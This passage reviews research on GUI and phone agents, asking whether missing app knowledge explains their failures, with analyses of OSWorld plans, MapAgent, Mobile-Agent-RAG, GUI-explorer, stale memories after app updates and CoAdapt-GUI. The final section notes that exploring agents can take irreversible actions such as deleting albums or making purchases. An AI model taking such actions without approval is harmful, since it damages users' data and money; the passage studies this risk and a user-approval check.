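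The human plans did not help most, even though people had checked them and o3's could contain invented menus. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote the human plans for *OSWorld-Human* to measure how many unnecessary steps agents take, so they listed the fewest steps that would complete each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Such a list may leave out details that a small model needs spelled out.

The difference of 2.59 points between the human plans and o3's, or about ten tasks out of 369, may also be due to chance. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran another small agent three times on nearly the same tasks, also with written help, and its success rate had a standard deviation of two to three points. The full gain from o3's plans, about 22 tasks, is harder to attribute to chance.

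If the gain is real, o3's training gave it useful information that the smaller model lacked or couldn't retrieve. This is plausible for OSWorld, which uses well-documented programs such as LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC. A larger model can supply usable instructions for these apps. If o3's training data barely mentioned an app, its plan would also be a guess, and a confident but wrong plan could leave the small agent worse off than no plan.

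The experiment doesn't separate lack of knowledge from poor planning, because a plan supplies both facts and the order of the steps. UI-TARS may have known most of the facts and needed help only with the planning. A cleaner test would give the agent the facts in no particular order and let it make the plan.

### Two failures in LibreOffice

Two individual failures come closer to that test. Both were on tasks that UI-TARS failed in all 32 attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

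In one task, the agent had to add a note to a slide, but it kept inserting comments or text boxes instead. In LibreOffice, the user has to turn on the notes pane from the View menu and then write the note below the slide. In the other task, the agent had to turn comma-separated text into a table, but it never specified the delimiter, the character that separates one cell from the next. Once the researchers supplied the missing knowledge, UI-TARS completed both tasks.

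Both failures involved real controls. LibreOffice has comments and text boxes, and the agent could insert them without error. Its plan was still ineffective, so a lack of app knowledge can produce bad plans even when the agent doesn't hallucinate controls or menus.

The failure with the note is good evidence for the common explanation. The agent could evidently click and type well enough, since telling it a fact about the notes pane fixed the problem. The delimiter failure is less clear. LibreOffice's conversion window has a setting for where to split the text, so an agent that read the window carefully could have worked out what to do. Telling it about the comma may have made up for careless reading as much as for ignorance. Shi and colleagues also chose these two examples from a larger set of persistent failures, only some of which they attribute to missing interface knowledge.

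### Whether knowledge is necessary, and whether it is enough

Shi and colleagues conclude that app knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for success. To test this, they converted 39 tasks into questions and compared the models' answers with their performance on the tasks. Models that answered correctly succeeded in only 0 to 20% of cases.

This is fairly strong evidence that knowing the answer isn't enough to complete the task. But a question can hardly cover everything a task requires, so some models may have known the fact in the question and failed because they didn't know another.

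It is harder to establish with these tasks that the knowledge is "necessary". The evidence would have to come from models that answered wrongly and then failed, but these models failed most of the time even when they answered correctly. If a model gave ten wrong answers and had a 10% chance of completing each of those tasks regardless of what it knew, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The claim is also too strong if it refers to what a model knows at the start. An agent that doesn't know where to find PDF export in the notes app can open the three-dot menu, try Print and find out.

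Nguyen and colleagues supplied knowledge to newer models on a larger scale. They paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks with a tutorial. For 110 tasks, they found the tutorial online and a person checked that following it completed the task. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote a tutorial, which nobody checked. All three agents in the table used versions of Qwen and could take up to 50 steps.

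| Model | Success without tutorials | Success with tutorials | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 |

The tutorials helped better models less, even as a share of their failures. They eliminated about 17% of the weakest model's failures and 7% of the strongest model's. This pattern would make sense if newer models already know much of what the tutorials contain, at least for OSWorld's well-documented programs. But like the plans, the tutorials combine facts with an order of steps.

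The researchers then had the agent propose three actions at each step, with the same model acting as a judge to pick one. With tutorials, Qwen3.8-27B completed 71.0% of tasks this way. Next, they showed the judge real screenshots of what would happen after each action, up to three steps ahead. This gave it close to perfect knowledge of those actions' effects, but raised the success rate to 72.3% at most, a difference that could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues examined the failures and found that the judge had trouble recognising progress and telling whether a task was complete.

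The question about the Freeform icon has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues count judging whether a task is complete as procedure knowledge, but the three models that answered yes needed to notice which icon was missing, and no fact about the Mac would have helped them.

How often missing knowledge causes failures also depends on the tasks. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) used a language model to label agents' failures on three benchmarks. On OSWorld, the most common label was "hidden operation blindness", which presumably refers to functions that the current screen doesn't show. On WebForge, the most common failure was mislocating elements, and on AgentNetBench it was misreading the screen's state. Testing on OSWorld alone may therefore make knowledge look more important than it is elsewhere.

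### Newer models on the same questions

Some models from 2026 have caught up with o3 on the benchmark. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.45% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its training included questions and answers based on software manuals and forums, and descriptions of how each action changed the screen. It scores 64.12% on action parameters, far above o3.

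Xu and colleagues also list success rates on OSWorld, which makes it possible to compare what models know with what they can do.

| Model | GUI Knowledge Bench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 75.45% | 56.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 72.90% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.84% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.53% | 62.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 54.12% | 43.5% |

Within the GUI-Owl family, models with higher knowledge scores complete more tasks, but they are also larger. This pattern does not hold across families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the most tasks in the table with the second-lowest knowledge score, and the smallest GUI-Owl completes more tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B despite answering far fewer questions correctly. Practice at operating apps probably explains much of this, since Xu and colleagues trained their models on many recorded trajectories as well as on facts.

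In *GUI-CIDER*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) tried adding only knowledge. They turned recorded trajectories into text that explains how to divide up a task and why each action had its effect, then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on it. The model's score on the benchmark rose from 65.23% to 66.51%. Xu and colleagues measured 67.84% for the same model without this training, so the gain is smaller than the difference between the two baseline measurements. On AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks, the share of tasks with every step right rose from 13.96% to 15.13%.

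Wu and colleagues point out that their small model now almost equals Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark. But the model they started from completes only about half as many OSWorld tasks as Claude, and a one-point gain in knowledge is unlikely to close that gap. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026. A high score from one of those models would mostly measure its knowledge of apps like Word and Chrome, which its training data covered well.

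## Remembered pages: MapAgent

In *MapAgent*, Kong, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an agent for Android phones that explores an unfamiliar app once, keeps notes on its screens, and reads the relevant notes before planning. They blame ineffective and hallucinated plans on models' lack of knowledge about real apps. Because the notes only describe screens and the model still has to write the plan, *MapAgent* is a somewhat more direct test of this common explanation than the ready-made plans that helped UI-TARS on OSWorld.

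### What a page record contains

MapAgent fills its memory before it receives any user's task. It explores an app on its own, a method it takes from an earlier agent, AppAgent, and keeps the trajectories. For every screen in a trajectory, a model that can read images receives the screen and the actions so far, and writes a record with four parts:

- a description of the page's content, structure and functions
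- its key controls, such as menus, buttons and toolbars
- the action path, a summary of how to get there from the first page
- a short label

In the notes app described earlier, the record of the print window might list "Save as PDF" among the controls and give the path "open a note, tap the three dots, choose Print". But a record has no field for what each control does, so the record of the open note would list the share icon but might not mention that it creates a web link.

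One trajectory can serve many tasks. Kong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has checked the general settings in Google Play, Android's app store. The last page it reached also shows other settings, so the same path leads to all of them.

An embedding model then turns each record into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. MapAgent keeps a separate store for each app. Many apps have a search bar and appearance settings, so with a shared store, the planner could use a record from one app in a plan for another. This would be the same kind of mistake as a model predicting a File menu because other programs have one.

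### From the first plan to the second

The planner first writes a coarse plan for the task without using the memory. A scheduler assigns each subtask to one of the installed apps. The software then uses each app's subtasks as a query to search that app's store, and picks the three records whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. The planner rewrites the plan for that app with these records in its input.

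The search can fail if the scheduler chooses the wrong app, because it then runs in the wrong store. It can also fail if the exploration never opened the right page, or return the wrong page because the wording is similar. For "save this note as a PDF", the search might return the settings page that exports all notes, and the planner would have to detect that this page produces plain text.

Two model roles carry out the finished plan. The Decision-maker receives the screen with each control numbered, reasons in text and chooses an action. The Judge compares the screens before and after the action, reports whether it worked and how far the task has progressed, and suggests what to do next. The Decision-maker receives this report before it acts again. It can also save information for later, such as a price to compare with another shop's. The Judge receives the plan but does not search the page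 memory.

Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a task involving the phone's Settings app and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The first plan handled Settings correctly but misplaced WeChat's dark mode setting. After the agent retrieved records of WeChat's pages, the second plan gave the correct path. The same model wrote both plans, so its general planning ability can't explain the difference. WeChat is one of the most widely used apps in the world, so the example also shows that a model can misplace a setting even in a well-known app. But this is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the planner may have done little more than copy the path from a record.

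### Results on real phones

*SPA-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 340 phone tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In each language, 150 tasks each use a single app and 20 use several. Kong and colleagues compared MapAgent with five other agents, all running on GPT-4o. The strongest of these was M3A, which also works from labelled screenshots but has no stored knowledge of the apps.

| Tasks | M3A | MapAgent |
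|---|---|---|
| English, one app | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Chinese, one app | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| English, several apps | 20% | 35% |
| Chinese, several apps | 10% | 35% |

M3A completed two more of the 150 English single-app tasks than MapAgent, but MapAgent completed 16 more in Chinese. The cross-app percentages come from only 40 tasks, of which MapAgent completed 14, against 6. Kong and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to splitting each task into single-app parts, which keeps the model's input short. On a second set of 60 tasks, MapAgent completed 45 and the next best agent completed 40.

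MapAgent and M3A differ in many ways besides the memory, so these results alone can't show that the memory helped. Kong and colleagues therefore ran MapAgent on the single-app tasks without the memory, and then without both the memory and the Judge.

| Version | English | Chinese | Chinese, level 1 | Chinese, level 2 | Chinese, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor Judge | 42.8% | 32.0% | 64% | 24% | 8% |
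| Judge only | 53.1% | 43.3% | 68% | 40% | 22% |
| Memory and Judge | 62.7% | 55.3% | 76% | 56% | 34% |

(The first two English figures don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 150, so those runs may have left out a few.)

Checking each action helped about as much as knowing the app's pages. The Judge, which does the checking and adds no app knowledge, accounts for 10.3 of the 19.9 points gained in English and 11.3 of the 23.3 gained in Chinese.

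The difficulty levels separate the two effects a little. SPA-Bench's tasks come in families of three, with each task extending the one before. At level 1, the Judge added 4 points, or two tasks out of 50, and the memory added 8. At level 2 each added 16, and at level 3 the Judge added 14 and the memory 12. It makes sense that a model needs less help keeping track of a short task, while not knowing where a setting is can ruin even a short one.

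MapAgent beats M3A only in Chinese, but its memory eliminated about a fifth of the remaining failures in both languages. Without the memory, MapAgent was already almost level with M3A in Chinese and 11 points behind in English, so most of the contrast between the two languages must come from other differences between the agents. The Chinese results therefore don't add support for the common explanation, under which stored pages should help more in Chinese if GPT-4o knows less about Chinese apps.

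Kong and colleagues did not test the memory without the Judge. The memory might help less on its own, because an agent that loses track of its progress can't carry out even a correct plan. It might also help more, if the two fix some of the same errors. Turning off the memory also removes the second round of planning, and a model may improve a plan just by rewriting it. A fairer comparison would have the planner rewrite its plan without records, or with records of irrelevant pages.

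The action paths cause another difficulty. As Kong and colleagues point out, a path acts as a worked example, which a model can imitate as well as learn from. The memory therefore supplies both facts and an order of steps, much as the written plans and tutorials for OSWorld did. Giving the planner each page's controls without its path would help separate their effects.

Using the memory added less than a second and about 0.2 cents per step, whereas the Judge added more than five seconds and raised the cost by 70 to 80%. These figures don't include the exploration that fills the memory.

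Kong and colleagues also sorted the full agent's failures on SPA-Bench by cause. They attributed 36% to poor recognition of the screen, 25% to misunderstanding the task or its context, 15% to errors in XML output (presumably the file in which Android lists a screen's controls), 12% to omitted steps, and 12% to other causes. The memory had already prevented some failures, so this breakdown can't show how often ignorance of the app caused failures without it. Omitted steps may still reflect missing knowledge, but even if they all did, poor screen recognition would account for many more of the remaining failures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model with better vision would probably fail in different proportions.

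### One store for plans and another for actions

MapAgent gives its stored knowledge only to the planner. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) argues that planning and acting need different kinds of knowledge. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives relevant stored text before it answers.) Its agent consists of a Manager that plans and an Operator that acts, each with its own store of knowledge.

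People created the Manager's store by carrying out tasks on real phones, and the researchers kept the shortest sequence that reliably worked for each task. For a task about finding a hotpot restaurant near a university, the stored steps run from opening Maps and typing the search to opening Notes and writing down the address. The Manager retrieves the three most similar tasks, but only at the start. The Operator has a store for each app, containing single actions from the agent's own runs that people checked and corrected. Each entry holds a subtask, a screenshot and an action, such as tapping the search icon at particular coordinates. The Operator retrieves one entry before each action.

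Zhou and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks, each using two or three apps. They compared their agent with Mobile-Agent-E, which they built it on and which lacks both stores. The completion rate is the share of a task's checklist items that the agent completed.

| Model | Success without stores | Success with stores | Completion without stores | Completion with stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 76% | 58.3% | 75.7% |
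| GPT-4o | 60% | 84% | 67.0% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 84% | 72.3% | 79.6% |

An agent succeeds here if it finishes within 30 steps, does not wrongly judge the task complete, and does not repeat an action more than five times in a row. Success can't require completing every checklist item, because an agent with an 84% success rate had a completion rate below 84%. The completion rate is therefore the better measure. The stores raised it by 17.4 points for Gemini but only 7.3 for Claude, which had the highest rate without them. The OSWorld tutorials also helped weaker models more.

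The test also favored stored knowledge. The benchmark's 50 tasks fall into five categories with very similar apps and steps, and the researchers used half the tasks to fill the stores and the other half for testing. Almost every task ends with writing a summary in Notes, so a stored plan for one restaurant search contains most of the plan for another. The paper gives the number of stored plans as 25 in one place and 50 in another. If 50 is right, the store may have held two plans per task or included plans for the test tasks.

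Zhou and colleagues removed each store in turn. They show the results only as charts, but the percentages they report for different errors allow a rough estimate of 13 failures with neither store, 11 with only the plans, 8 with only the actions, and 6 with both. If this is right, plans alone prevented two failures and actions alone prevented five. With so few tasks the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that bad plans were the main problem.

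A component that checks each action, similar to MapAgent's Judge, mattered more than either store. Without it, success fell from 76% to 24%. Without the component that takes notes during a task, success fell to 20%, because the agent could no longer summarize what it had found.

The need for human effort limits this approach. Building the stores for 25 tasks took about five hours and an estimated $74 in model fees. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent still failed on screens the stores did not cover.

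### Records of other tasks

Both systems assume that records of past tasks will help with new ones. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaReplay* that this depends on how similar the tasks are. On AndroidWorld, another benchmark of phone tasks, they gave a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash, the most similar records from memory at each step. Success rose from 63.6% to 77.3% on 22 tasks that differed from a recorded one only in details such as a name or date. It fell from 39.6% to 25.0% on 48 tasks where the memory held only other tasks from the same app.

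That fall suggests that MapAgent might have the same problem, since its memory is meant to help with such tasks. But MapAgent differs in that it retrieves summaries of pages and uses them only for planning, which may make irrelevant material easier to ignore. Bai and colleagues avoided the loss with an agent that decides at each step whether to repeat the recorded action, replace its details or ignore it. This agent completed 41.7% of the 48 tasks. Repeating the records word for word worked poorly even on the 22 closely matched tasks, solving only 9.1% of them.

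The form of a memory also matters. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* reports that an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini misread the screen less often and made fewer planning errors when it received full screenshots from past tasks. But it overlooked hidden functions more often, by 11.7 points, and misplaced more clicks. Screenshots evidently don't teach a model what is behind an app's menus, which MapAgent's written paths at least describe explicitly.

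### After an app update

A stored page can become outdated when the app changes. If the notes app moved PDF export from Print to the share icon, MapAgent would retrieve the old path and plan around a control that no longer exists. The memory would then cause hallucinated plans, and the model might rely on it more than on its own guess. Kong and colleagues describe no step that checks the app's version or discards old pages. The Judge might detect a failed action, but only after the agent had tried it.

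*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) measured the harm from outdated records on nine Android apps, using two versions of each. In the new version, a small model completed 47.7% of tasks without recorded paths. Its success rate fell to 37.6% when it followed paths recorded on the old version and rose to about 93% with paths recorded on the new one.

When an update broke a step, the agent still found something to tap in 62.2% of cases, and it typically took three more steps before detecting a mismatch. Updates that only moved controls lowered performance by 8.4 points on average, and those that added a dialog or permission request lowered it by 12.7.

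These figures exaggerate the risk from a typical update, because Wu and colleagues chose versions that changed a screen along a recorded path. Many updates change little that matters to an agent. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark covering 80 Chinese apps, reports that two months of updates shifted agents' scores by no more than 5%. The small model in REBASE also replayed recorded actions, whereas MapAgent's planner reads a summary and could in principle adapt it.

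More detailed memories probably go out of date sooner. *MobiAgent* (2025) makes this point about tap coordinates, which can change with a new phone or app version. By that reasoning, Mobile-Agent-RAG's store of actions should go out of date sooner than its store of plans. MobiAgent checks that the expected control is still there before it reuses an action. *MAGNET* (2026) instead ranks stored workflows by how often and how recently the agent has used them, so outdated ones gradually fall in the ranking. But right after an app update, a popular old workflow could still rank near the top.

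Wu and colleagues repair the stored paths when an app changes. Software in the cloud replays them on the new version without calling a model, and a larger model then corrects the steps that fail. The phone also checks each step as it goes. This raised success to 93.8%, about the same as with fresh recordings. Success was 13.3 points lower when the researchers sent the phone's small model written advice instead of corrected actions.

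Letting the agent write its own notes does not prevent the problem. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents learned to use software tools that later changed. Outdated experience lost much of the benefit of valid experience, whether agents kept it in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded a field or value from the old version. Agents that had used a tool more often relied more on their experience.

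An old record can still help if the app has changed only modestly and the agent can adapt. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that writes a manual for each app it uses. In an app new to its model, the agent needed a median of 18.5 steps without the manual and 6 or 7 with it. An update then replaced two of the app's tabs with a single hub page. The agent took 6 steps with the old manual, compared with 13 to 15 without it. In a familiar preinstalled app, the manual made no difference because the model had already learned the route.

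## Learning an app by trying it: GUI-explorer

MapAgent's page records come from an agent that has already used the app. The usefulness of such records depends on what the agent tried and what it wrote down. Without a manual or a human demonstration, it can learn about the app only by using the controls and seeing what happens.

### Random clicks and assigned tasks

*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used software that clicked at random through each Android app for half an hour to an hour, recording every screen and the actions that connected them. A language model then described each control's function. The resulting table lists these descriptions with the taps that lead to each control from the app's first screen.

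During a task, AutoDroid finds the listed functions closest in meaning to the user's request and adds hints to the controls that lead to them. In one calendar app, for example, the button that deletes all events is in the settings, reached through "More options", a label that doesn't suggest deleting events. When the user asks to remove all events, the model's text version of the first screen includes a hint that "More options" leads to a page where this is possible.

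With GPT-4, AutoDroid chose every action correctly in 71.3% of 158 tasks, 39.7 percentage points more than an earlier design using the same model. Some of that gain comes from other changes, such as a shorter list of controls and automatic scrolling. When Wen and colleagues tested the notes separately, the share of tasks completed rose much more than the share of individual actions that were correct. That makes sense if a task usually has only one or two steps that depend on a fact the model lacks.

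In *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the agent explores an app by trying to complete a given task in at most 40 steps. After each action, it compares the screens before and after and writes down what the control did. If it lands on an irrelevant page, such as an advertisement, it goes back. In later tasks, the agent receives the notes on the controls shown on the current screen.

On 45 tasks in nine popular apps, GPT-4 completed 48.9% without notes, 73.3% with notes from its own exploration, 84.4% with notes from watching a person, and 95.6% with notes that people wrote by hand. These notes describe controls one at a time and leave the order of steps to the model, so this is a cleaner test of the common explanation than the plans and tutorials for OSWorld. The handwritten notes eliminated 21 of 23 failures, which suggests that GPT-4 could plan these tasks once it had the facts.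 However, the tasks were short, limited to ten steps, and a person who knows the tasks may describe exactly the controls that those tasks require. The agent's own notes eliminated only 11 failures, so it missed or misdescribed a good deal while exploring.

Neither agent did well on later benchmarks. On AndroidWorld with GPT-4o, AppAgent completed 14.9% of tasks and AutoDroid 15.7%, while M3A, which has no notes, completed 40.5%. Notes evidently don't make up for an agent's other weaknesses.

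### Goals from the app's own list of screens

Random clicking wastes time, and assigned tasks require someone to think of them. *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lets a model set its own goals, but restricts them using the manifest, a file in every Android app that lists the app's "activities", which are roughly its screens. The manifest for the music player Retro Music includes `DriveModeActivity` and `ShareInstagramStory`.

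The model receives this list with a screenshot of the current screen and proposes concrete goals, such as opening the settings and turning on Drive Mode. Without the list, it might hallucinate a plan to explore a function that the app doesn't have.

GUI-explorer pursues each goal for up to 30 steps. It then proposes further goals from where it ends up, and later restores an earlier state of the phone to try the alternatives. The settings allow ten goals at each point and five levels of depth, so a complete search would involve more than 100,000 goals per app. The explorations produced about 1,300 notes on 46 apps, or about 28 per app, so most of those goals must have gone untried or led back to the same controls.

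To test whether the manifest helps, Xie and colleagues ran the agent on tasks from two AndroidWorld apps. It completed 16.7% of the tasks without exploration, 22.2% when screenshots alone suggested the exploration goals, and 33.3% when screenshots and the manifest both did. These percentages are consistent with 3, 4 and 6 tasks out of 18, so they are weak evidence.

### From a tap to a note

GUI-explorer makes its notes from the transitions it recorded while exploring. It first discards those in which the screens before and after the action look almost identical, because the action probably had no effect. For each remaining transition, a model receives both screenshots, with the control marked, and writes one or two sentences about what the control does in general. GUI-explorer stores this text with a small picture of the control. If a later transition involves a control that looks nearly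 the same, it can add the new description to the existing note.

The agent can learn from a failed attempt. If it tries to turn on Drive Mode and fails, it has still found out what half a dozen buttons do. A memory that stores only completed tasks would keep nothing from that attempt.

When the agent works on a user's task, the software looks up notes whose pictures resemble each control on the screen. The model then compares the notes in pairs, choosing the one more useful for the user's instruction, and a merge sort turns these choices into a full ranking. Sorting eight notes takes at most 17 comparisons. The agent receives the ranked notes as tips before it chooses an action.

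GUI-explorer's notes describe a control's immediate effect but not what can be reached through it, whereas MapAgent's records include the path to each page. In the notes app described earlier, GUI-explorer's note on the three-dot button might describe it as opening a menu of further actions, but a planner reading that would not know to look there for PDF export. AutoDroid's hints do give the planner this kind of information on the first screen.

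In one of GUI-explorer's failures, the agent guessed from convention that the Booking.com app's currency setting was under "Preferences". It looked there until it ran out of steps, but the setting was under "Payment details".

### What the notes added

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout their tests on phone tasks. On the hardest English single-app tasks in SPA-Bench, GUI-explorer completed 53.7%, compared with 42.0% for M3A, 14.0% for AppAgent and 12.0% for AutoDroid. Xie and colleagues call the lead over M3A a 28.1% absolute improvement, but it is 11.7 points. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, GUI-explorer completed 47.4% and M3A 40.5%. Aria-UI, an agent that specialises in locating interface elements, completed 44.8%, only three tasks fewer than GUI-explorer.

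Removing the notes lowered GUI-explorer's SPA-Bench score by 12.2 points, if the paper's percentages are percentage points. That leaves about 41.5%, nearly the same as M3A's score, so the notes seem to account for GUI-explorer's whole advantage over M3A. In MapAgent, by contrast, checking each action contributed about as much as the stored pages.

Notes from AndroidWorld's apps raised the SPA-Bench score by 4.3 points over no notes. About a third of the benefit may therefore come from general lessons about how phone apps behave, and the rest from facts about particular apps. SPA-Bench has only about 50 tasks at this level, so this split is a rough estimate.

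The notes can be wrong. In a separate test with 500 controls, models had to explain what each control did, and an answer counted as correct if it contained at least half of the keywords chosen by annotators. GPT-4o got 18.2% wrong when it saw only the screen before the tap, and 13.4% wrong when it also saw the result. GUI-explorer relies on the second task to write its notes. At that error rate, about 170 of its 1,300 notes would be false or too vague to pass.

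GPT-4o's 18.2% also means that it could identify most controls just by looking at them. Exploration helps mainly with the minority of controls that don't follow convention, and the notes are most likely to be wrong about those same controls.

Using the notes is slow. Each step took an average of 66 seconds, including 28 for ranking, and cost about 6.4 cents.

### AndroidWorld since GPT-4o

Scores on AndroidWorld, where people complete about 80% of tasks, have since risen far above 47.4%. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 and 82.6% for its own agent, and the agent in *Coati* averaged 86.5% over three trials in November 2026.

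Some published scores are hard to reproduce. FinalRun's developers reported 97.4% for their agent, which adds app knowledge to M3A's design. *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured 71.6% for the same agent, and *Coati* measured 59.9% under its own conditions.

AndroidWorld is also fairly easy by current standards. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) lists a score of 76.7% on it for a large version of the phone model MAI-UI, but only 39.7% on MobileWorld, whose tasks are longer and often span several apps. In July, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported 82.1% even on MobileWorld. These scores are for whole agents, so they can't show how much a current model gains from exploring an app first.

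### Changing the notes and the weights

GUI-explorer leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning, or training on scored attempts, raised a small model's success by 26.1 points on new versions of its training tasks but by only 8.3 points in unseen apps. Much of what a model learns from practice in some apps evidently doesn't carry over to others.

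CoAdapt-GUI practises in the unseen app. In each round it picks a practice task and up to two versions of its written notes, then attempts the task four times with each version. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The versions are rated against each other, much as chess players are, and a version that leads to more successes moves up. Claude Opus 4.7 compares the successful and failed attempts and proposes a revision, which is tested in later rounds.

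The same attempts train a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Each attempt counts by how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group:

A = r − r̄

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one of four attempts succeeds, that attempt gets a value of 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

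Better notes can break that deadlock. On a maze task in the Chrome browser, the agent scored zero with every version of the notes for the first 11 rounds. In round 12, it averaged 0.25 with a revised version but still scored zero with the original. The revised notes included instructions to deal with first-launch screens, check that each action had changed something, and try another approach after repeated failures.

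These notes contain hardly any app knowledge in the sense used here. Guo and colleagues deliberately exclude app names, button labels and coordinates. Each note records when a procedure applies, its steps, common failures and how to check the result. One note for a map app explains that an empty search result may only mean that the map shows the wrong area.

The researchers ran two tests. In the first, UI-TARS-7B practiced in five unseen apps, with eight practice tasks and a nominal 50 updates per app, and was then tested on new versions of the same kinds of task. In the second, Qwen3-VL-8B practiced in 13 unseen apps, with 20 rounds and at most 160 attempts per app, and was then tested on different kinds of task in 12 of them. For the second test, the table also separates apps in categories covered by earlier training, such as finance, from apps in new categories, such as maps.

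| What changes | First test | Second test | Second test, familiar categories | Second test, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Adds notes from other apps | 28.8% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Weights only | 37.5% | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Notes only | 35.0% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Notes and weights | 45.0% | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Changing both worked best in each test. But in new categories the gain was only 4.9 points (two or three of 51 test attempts), after up to 160 practice attempts per app. Nearly all the benefit came in apps similar to those the model had already practised in.

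The 9.5-point gain from notes alone in the second test complicates the common explanation. General advice about procedure and checking helped even though it didn't cover where anything was, so some failures in unseen apps come from poor procedure or checking. The small gain in new categories would make sense if those apps also required facts that the notes leave out, but the experiment can't confirm this because no version received such facts.

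CoAdapt-GUI also depends on a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks include one for each task, but someone who installs a new app doesn't have one.

### What agents overlook when nobody sets a task

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration with no user task to guide it. An agent receives a running app, sees only its screen, and uses a pointer and keyboard. It decides what to try and when to stop, then writes a working copy of the app. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, tests the copy against a hidden list of functions.

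An agent can fail here by never finding a function, by misreading what it sees, or by understanding the function but failing to rebuild it. The benchmark has 1,446 required functions across 54 apps and websites, and the comparison of five systems covers 42 of those apps and websites. Each function earns 1 point if the copy reproduces it fully, 0.5 if it reproduces it partly, 0.25 if it has only a placeholder, and 0 if the function is broken. "Found" in the table is the share of functions with some evidence in the exploration screenshots that the agent reached them.

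| Model | Actions | Minutes | Found | Points per found function | Points per function | Fully rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 134 | 113 | 37.7% | 0.598 | 0.530 | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 168 | 45 | 35.2% | 0.560 | 0.472 | 18.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 103 | 90 | 25.9% | 0.459 | 0.362 | 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76 | 29 | 34.9% | 0.445 | 0.352 | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 25 | 18.7% | 0.423 | 0.277 | 5.2% |

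The agents chose to stop early, as the limit on actions was too high to affect them. Claude Opus 4.8 took 59 actions on average and left evidence of reaching less than a fifth of the functions. On the 16 websites in the comparison, 239 of the 513 functions showed no evidence of being reached by any of the five systems. The systems did worst on rules that run automatically, such as those in the project planner Trello, leaving no evidence of discovering them and earning almost no credit.

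The "found" figure probably understates what the agents saw, because a second judge worked from a sample of the screenshots. Even so, Kimi K3 earned more than half of the possible points with evidence that it had found only 37.7% of the functions. Some of those points may have come from functions it built without having seen them. Many of the targets are famous products such as Reddit and Google Calendar, and a model that knows what calendars usually do can guess correctly. For an app that breaks the conventions, guessing this way would produce functions that the original doesn't have.

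Systems also often failed to reproduce the functions they found. In the geometry tool Desmos, two of the five systems reached a function involving chains of intersections, but none of the copies reproduced it. The scores don't show whether those two systems misread the function or couldn't program it, and each system had only one run per app. For planning, the low share of functions found matters more than the failures to rebuild them, because an agent doesn't need to program an app to use it.

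### Actions that can't be undone

Exploration takes a lot of time and computing power, partly because it has to be repeated when apps change. Xie and colleagues counted 30 versions of Amazon's shopping app in 2024, although Wen and colleagues describe the hour or so of preparation per app as a one-time step. CoAdapt-GUI's practice in the second test took 9 to 10 hours per app on a high-end graphics processor.

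The danger is harder to reduce, because the surest way to find out what a button does is to press it, and that may delete a photo album, send a message or buy something. AutoDroid prompts the model to flag risky actions during a user's task and waits for the user's approval. In five apps, 75.0% of its warnings were justified, and it caught 80.5% of the risky actions. If a task has three such actions and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all three is about 52%. Adding the check lowered task completion from 75.4% to 68.5%. The check also doesn't cover the random clicking, which happens before any user gives a task.

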